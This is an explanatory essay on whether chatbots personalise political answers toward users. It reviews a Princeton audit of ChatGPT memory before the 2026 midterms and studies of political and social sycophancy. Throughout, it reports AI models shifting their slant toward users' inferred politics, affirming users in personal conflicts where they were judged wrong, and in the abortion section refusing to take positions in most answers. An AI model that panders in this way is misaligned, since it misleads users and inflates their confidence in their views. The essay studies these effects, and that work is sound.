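Chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, so scores differ even when nothing about the user has changed. Suppose a Republican asks about tariffs four times, twice without memory and twice with it. The answers without memory score −1 and 0, and both answers with memory score +1. The averages are −0.5 and +1, so the answers move 1.5 points toward the user. (For a Democrat, the same four answers would give −1.5.) However, the two answers without memory differ by 1 point. An answer with memory differs from one without it by 1.5 points on average, so only 0.5 points of that difference exceed ordinary variation. Four answers to one person are too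 few to tell a small lean from noise, so a test needs many users.

### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University ran this test on the real accounts of 160 American ChatGPT users from 31 October to 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. They first reported their party, ideology and voting intentions to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Examples included how the tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race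 if the cost of living mattered most.

The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory.

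Answers with and without memory differed from each other more than two answers without memory did, by an extra 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale (p < 0.001). Memory also moved answers toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05). If the answer without memory were perfectly balanced, memory could move it at most 3 points toward the user, so 0.08 points is less than 3 percent of the possible movement.

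That average could mean that nearly every answer shifted by a tiny amount, or that about one answer in 36 shifted by the full 3 points and the rest not at all. The group's two published examples are large shifts. In Michigan, a Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy received a balanced answer (0) without memory, but with memory the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. In Ohio, a Republican whose main concern was prescription drug prices received a Democratic-leaning answer (−1.5) without memory and a balanced one (0) with it. Both answers moved toward the user's side, but the Republican's became balanced, so movement toward the user can make an answer less one-sided.

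The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but that would happen about a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. The group found no substantial differences in tone or in ChatGPT's sources, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a note on the audit for the journalism site Nieman Lab, reports that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

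The Algorithms+Elections Project calls these results preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. Its baseline answers may also be partly personalised, because even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the service. If ChatGPT adjusts its answers to any of these, the adjustment appears in both sets of answers and subtracting the baseline removes it, so the audit may understate the total effect of personalisation. The audit also included only people willing to let researchers send questions through their accounts, though participants could read every answer and hide parts of it before sharing.

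The Princeton audit still has a great advantage over earlier ones, most of which queried models through the developer interface, where ChatGPT's memory doesn't operate. The Columbia Journalism Review had pointed out that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news a chatbot presents. In the audit, memory changed the slant of answers most on questions about news.

### A label or an opinion

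The audit measured the combined effect of everything in ChatGPT's memory, which could include a person's job, home town, hobbies and political remarks. Experiments with invented users can show which kind of information matters. In an early experiment of this kind, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking it factual questions (*Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*). A model can also learn about a user in ways other than a stated affiliation.

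Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of the user's stated opinion. They wrote 450 short, neutral news items on subjects such as energy and welfare, each with evidence for both the left and the right. One reported that stricter air-quality rules had increased both investment in renewable energy and manufacturers' costs. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: no information about the user, a description of the user's political group, an opinion in the user's own words, or both the description and the opinion. The descriptions were based on nine groups in a Pew Research Center typology, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

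All 13 models moved toward the position they associated with the label, even though the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded more to the label tended to respond less to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). The table shows the distance between each model's shift for right-leaning users and its shift for left-leaning users.

| Model | Label only | Opinion only |
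|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi-K2.5's answers moved against the opinions users expressed, so its excess on that signal was negative. Qwen3-32B's answers barely moved (1.1). In a test that used only stated opinions, both models would have appeared free of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or mirror their views, but Kimi-K2.5 was the most responsive to labels.

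With both signals present, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. Once one signal had moved a model, the other added little. When the signals conflicted, models sometimes followed the label. Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who had just argued for the left-leaning position. If chatbots with memory behave similarly, memory would matter most for people who ask neutral questions, because people who state their politics in every question already supply most of the signal.

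Shifts caused by a label also tended to come with fewer obvious signs of bias than shifts caused by an opinion. The judges flagged 18 percent of answers as presenting one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, 30 percent when it had a label, and 38 percent when it had an opinion. The shares that left out one side's facts were 9, 20 and 28 percent. The weaker signs of bias with a label fit the subtle slant in the Princeton audit.

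The sizes of these shifts are weak evidence about ordinary use. Fu and colleagues gave the model a full paragraph about the user's political group, and few users' stored memories would contain anything so explicit. Another AI model wrote the news items and opinions, and human ratings of a sample of answers agreed only moderately with the judges' scores (a correlation of 0.63).

### Politics inferred from other conversations

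People rarely tell a chatbot their political group, so its memory usually contains only hints of it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested the effect of such hints with new ChatGPT accounts. They gave one invented user four opinions typical of Republican voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and gave another user the opposite opinions. A third account supplied neutral answers for comparison. They conveyed the opinions through either memory or custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. They never mentioned a party. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects.

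The answers reflected the politics that the opinions implied, and the two features had similar effects. The Republican user's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while the Democratic user's mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The neutral account's answers were closest in vocabulary to those for the Democrat with custom instructions. The baseline therefore seems to have been closer to the Democrat, so a small movement for that user would not mean that the answers suited them less. There were too few accounts and questions to estimate how large the movement usually is.

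Getting opinions into ChatGPT's memory was difficult. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated the statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored nothing. They then argued for abortion rights in a longer conversation, and ChatGPT saved a summary after eight messages. It stored the same user's support for diversity programmes and gun control at the first attempt, in new chats. For the Republican user, it stored nothing after 11 messages in favour of gun rights. OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature, but the software still selects which parts of a person's conversations to keep. Two people with equally strong opinions could therefore end up with quite different stored memories, and so get different answers.

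*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot provided for the study anything they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as background and compared the answers with those the models gave without it.

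In the political part, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini each explained a policy the government could adopt on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how well each explanation matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Overall, the background made no significant difference to the ratings, which improved only where the model could tell what the student's politics were. Ratings rose by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 mini with each additional point, on a five-point scale, for how accurately the model had described the student's views. GPT-4.1 mini described the views of 71 percent of students at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45 percent for Claude.

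Students rated the answer with background differently from the one without it in 48 percent of pairs. Jain and colleagues take this to mean that users notice the difference. But they did not show students two answers that both lacked background, so ordinary variation between runs could account for much of the 48 percent. The Princeton audit avoids this problem by repeating questions.

Agreement followed a different pattern from political slant. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts in which users of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that did not suggest any wrongdoing. The figures show the change in percentage points from answers given without background.

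| Model | Summary of the user, as in a memory feature | The user's full conversations | Unrelated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45 | +12 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33 | +2 | not reported as a rise |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +16 | +4 | +5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | no significant change | +25 | +15 |
| GPT-5.1 | no significant change | no significant change | not reported as a rise |

The last column is a control that uses conversations from a public dataset containing nothing about the student. These conversations still made three of the models more agreeable, and for GPT-4.1 mini they had as large an effect as the student's own. A researcher who compared only answers with and without background would have mistaken this effect for personalisation. A test of political direction is less exposed to this error, since there is no reason to expect extra text with no information about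 the user to move Democrats' answers left and Republicans' answers right.

The summaries came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. GPT-5.1's results show that extra agreement isn't inevitable, although the model failed to suggest wrongdoing in 41 percent of its answers even without any background.

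### Four remarks about abortion

A model can also learn a person's politics within a single conversation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, by the political scientist Joan Timoneda, tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. In those on abortion, the user made four remarks that revealed a view and then asked whether abortion should be legal. The view varied between conversations, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and in a control condition the user revealed nothing beforehand. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

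The replies to the four remarks already differed widely between systems. After the last remark, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems moved closer to the user with each remark. Claude stayed at the midpoint for three remarks and moved toward strong conservatives only at the fourth (2.97), though each of those replies also argued for exceptions in cases such as rape. Grok argued against strong liberals, averaging 3.49. Google's Gemma leaned toward strong liberals for three remarks and then returned to the middle.

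When the user asked the question directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only system that usually took a position. Its average answers show why the baseline matters:

| User | Average answer | Movement toward the user | Fraction of the largest possible movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed nothing | 6.79 | | |
| Liberal (highest average) | 8.40 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Strongly conservative | 4.82 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

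The answers moved further for conservatives in points, but a smaller fraction of the way to their end of the scale, because they started further from it. Dividing by the largest possible movement is the same adjustment that Coleman's index makes for group size. Conservatives ended up with a moderate answer and liberals with a congenial one, so the two groups could reasonably disagree about whom the system had accommodated more. (The averages for users who revealed their views also include replies to two follow-up requests for a direct answer, so the comparison is approximate.)

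The other five systems refused to take a position in 76 to 100 percent of their answers, counting replies that set out both sides without choosing between them as refusals. Gemma refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and in about 3 percent of those to everyone else. A slant score doesn't measure this difference in treatment. Claude also refused every user who had revealed nothing, so there is no baseline score to subtract. If the researcher scored each refusal as 5, most of these systems would look balanced. The few answers that took a position were often not balanced. DeepSeek's, for example, ranged from 0.09 for strong conservatives to 8.21 at the liberal end.

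Grok 4.3 shows a different pattern, with answers that moved toward conservatives and slightly away from liberals. Its answers averaged 0.07 for strong conservatives and 4.05 for strong liberals, compared with 5.00 for the very few users who had revealed nothing and got an answer. Grok refused most of the time, so these averages come from a minority of conversations.

Whether the systems moved toward the user also depended on the subject. All six did so on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a trivial control question. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user much the same answer. So the systems can accommodate users, and whether they do so on a political subject seems to depend on their training and instructions. DeepSeek, which had mostly refused to discuss abortion, answered and accommodated most users on Catalan independence, while Claude refused nearly everyone.

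Longer conversations with simulated users have produced larger effects than the Princeton audit found. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok converged toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. AI models played the users and never stated their ideology. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different politics, whereas the Princeton group found no substantial difference in sources. Random drift would move about half of conversations toward the user, so 60 percent is only modestly above chance. The effects were strongest for extreme characters, and an AI model playing a committed partisan for a whole conversation probably gives much clearer signals than a real person does in a year of mostly nonpolitical requests.

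### Questions that already lean

A chatbot that has no information about a person can still give them a one-sided answer if they ask a one-sided question. Suppose a Democrat asks "How have the tariffs hurt families?" instead of "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The invented scores below use the Princeton scale.

| Question | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | −0.1 |
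| Slanted | −1.0 | −1.1 |

The slanted question moves the answer by 1 point and memory moves it by 0.1. A researcher who asks the slanted question with memory on and off would correctly attribute 0.1 to memory. The 1 point from the slant would count as part of the baseline, because the user wrote the question. The Google Search study also counted search terms as part of the baseline. In this example, that method leaves out most of the reason the answer is congenial to the user.

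This source of one-sided answers was already a concern before chatbots had much memory. Jain and colleagues recount that in 2024 Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people searched more selectively when they used language models to learn about political subjects, and called the result a "generative echo chamber". Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite similar evidence that a conversational search system can increase selective exposure and polarisation even if the underlying model is designed to be neutral. A conversation gives people more chances to steer the answers than a single search does, since each follow-up question can pursue the part of the last answer that they liked.

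The answer still depends partly on the model. Asked the question about hurt families, one model might list harms and another might point out that some industries gained. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of what the model knows about the user, a researcher has to vary both. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, OpenAI already writes each of about 500 test questions in five versions with different slants and grades the answers for bias, but that test doesn't vary the user. The Princeton audit varied what the model knew about the user but gave people neutral questions. Neither shows what happens when partisans ask their own questions in their own accounts, where both effects would be present.

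The language of a question also affects a chatbot's answers. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19 percent of those asked in English. Turning off the chatbot's memory would not remove such a difference.

### Where the agreement comes from

Most accounts of sycophancy blame the way developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how strong that preference is. It applied an AI grader to three public collections of such comparisons and calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable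 one.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers' votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in every collection, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, where agreeing is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which human raters teach models to flatter. Some results still fit that account. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.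 A weak preference could also have a larger effect once a model is trained to satisfy it, but the comparisons alone can't show how much larger.

Developers also use AI models to grade answers, and the grading instructions can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour agreement. They then trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Emphasising values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

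The largest effect they measured came from placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question, which raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Conversations with a different person also raised the rate, which suggests that part of the effect comes from personal talk rather than knowledge of the user. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it, whereas unrelated conversations made some of Jain and colleagues' models more agreeable.

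Their test counts only agreement with claims that should be corrected, but many political questions have no correct answer. When a conservative who wants lower taxes asks which candidate fits that wish, an answer that suits the user's politics may be accurate. Movement toward the user, as defined at the start of this section, includes such answers as well as flattery, just as inbreeding homophily includes ties to both chosen friends and classmates.

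### A lean that everyone receives

Some evidence suggests that chatbots may instead bring people's opinions closer together. Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and others in which they changed people's preferences for candidates and policies. A model that gave everyone the same answer and persuaded them of it would make opinions more alike. Digital Trends reports that in a Washington Post test, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to 80 percent of the political questions, while Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent.

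If ChatGPT gives every user an answer that scores −1, the movement toward the user is zero for both Democrats and Republicans, because the answer is the same whether or not ChatGPT knows anything about the user. The answers are congenial to Democrats and not to Republicans, but this difference comes from the baseline, not from an excess over it. X's algorithm similarly moved both parties' feeds to the right.

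The two effects can also operate together, and the result depends on their sizes. Suppose a Democrat's opinion is −2, a Republican's is +2, and each moves a tenth of the way toward the answer they read. If both read an answer of −1, their opinions become −1.9 and +1.7, and the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6. If memory shifts each answer by 0.08 toward the reader, as in the Princeton audit, they read answers of −1.08 and −0.92, and the gap shrinks to about 3.62. Personalisation of that size would hardly slow the convergence. With the much larger shifts that Fu and colleagues found in some models, the opinions could stay as far apart as before or move further apart. The calculation assumes that people find answers they dislike as persuasive as answers they like, and that they keep using a chatbot that disagrees with them. The second assumption is doubtful for Republicans who can switch to Grok.

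### Effects on the people who ask

An answer that matches a user's existing view may not change it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either read a statement on a controversial subject or debated it with a chatbot that argued a position. Within these single debates, people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots moved substantially toward the people they were arguing with. Both sides shifted more when the chatbot had information about the participant, and participants' personal stories were the messages most likely to prompt a change.

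Fu and colleagues cite work by Rathje and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that conversations with AI can make people's attitudes on contested issues more extreme and inflate their confidence in biased views. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence", but they studied advice on personal matters, so the result may not apply to politics. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that models affirmed the user in 42 percent of cases where people on Reddit had judged the behaviour inappropriate.

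The findings on opinions and on confidence are compatible, because a person can keep the same opinion and become surer of it. A simple model of the loop between user and chatbot shows how. Suppose the user's opinion is +2 and the chatbot's answer is 0. After every exchange, the answer moves 10 percent of the way toward the user's opinion and the opinion moves 1 percent of the way toward the answer, roughly the imbalance that the debate experiment suggests. The two eventually meet at

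(10 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 + 1) = 1.82

The chatbot ends up agreeing with the user, whose views barely change. This loop doesn't make anyone more extreme, and it moderates the user slightly.

A user's confidence behaves differently if they treat the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure of a claim, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and each agreeable answer multiplies the odds by 1.2. After ten conversations the odds are 9.3 to 1 and the person is 90 percent sure. If the chatbot agreed only because its memory contained the person's opinion, those ten answers carried no information about whether the claim was true. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, describe a similar feedback loop in which users become more and more confident.

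The strength of this lock-in depends mainly on how much weight people give to a chatbot's agreement. Someone who knows that the chatbot remembers their politics could discount its agreement entirely, and the odds would stay at 1.5. But the shifts in the Princeton audit were in emphasis, and Fu and colleagues' models adjusted to a label without mentioning it, so users may not know when to discount the agreement. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether answers that mirror a person's views change those views over time, and a single debate can't show this either.

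Lock-in would also affect the test. Turning memory off removes what the chatbot has stored, but it doesn't restore the user's original level of confidence. Someone who has become surer that tariffs hurt families will probably ask more questions that assume it, and the memory-off answers to those questions will lean the same way. Part of the chatbot's past influence would then count as the user's own contribution, as happens when people follow accounts because a feed once recommended them.
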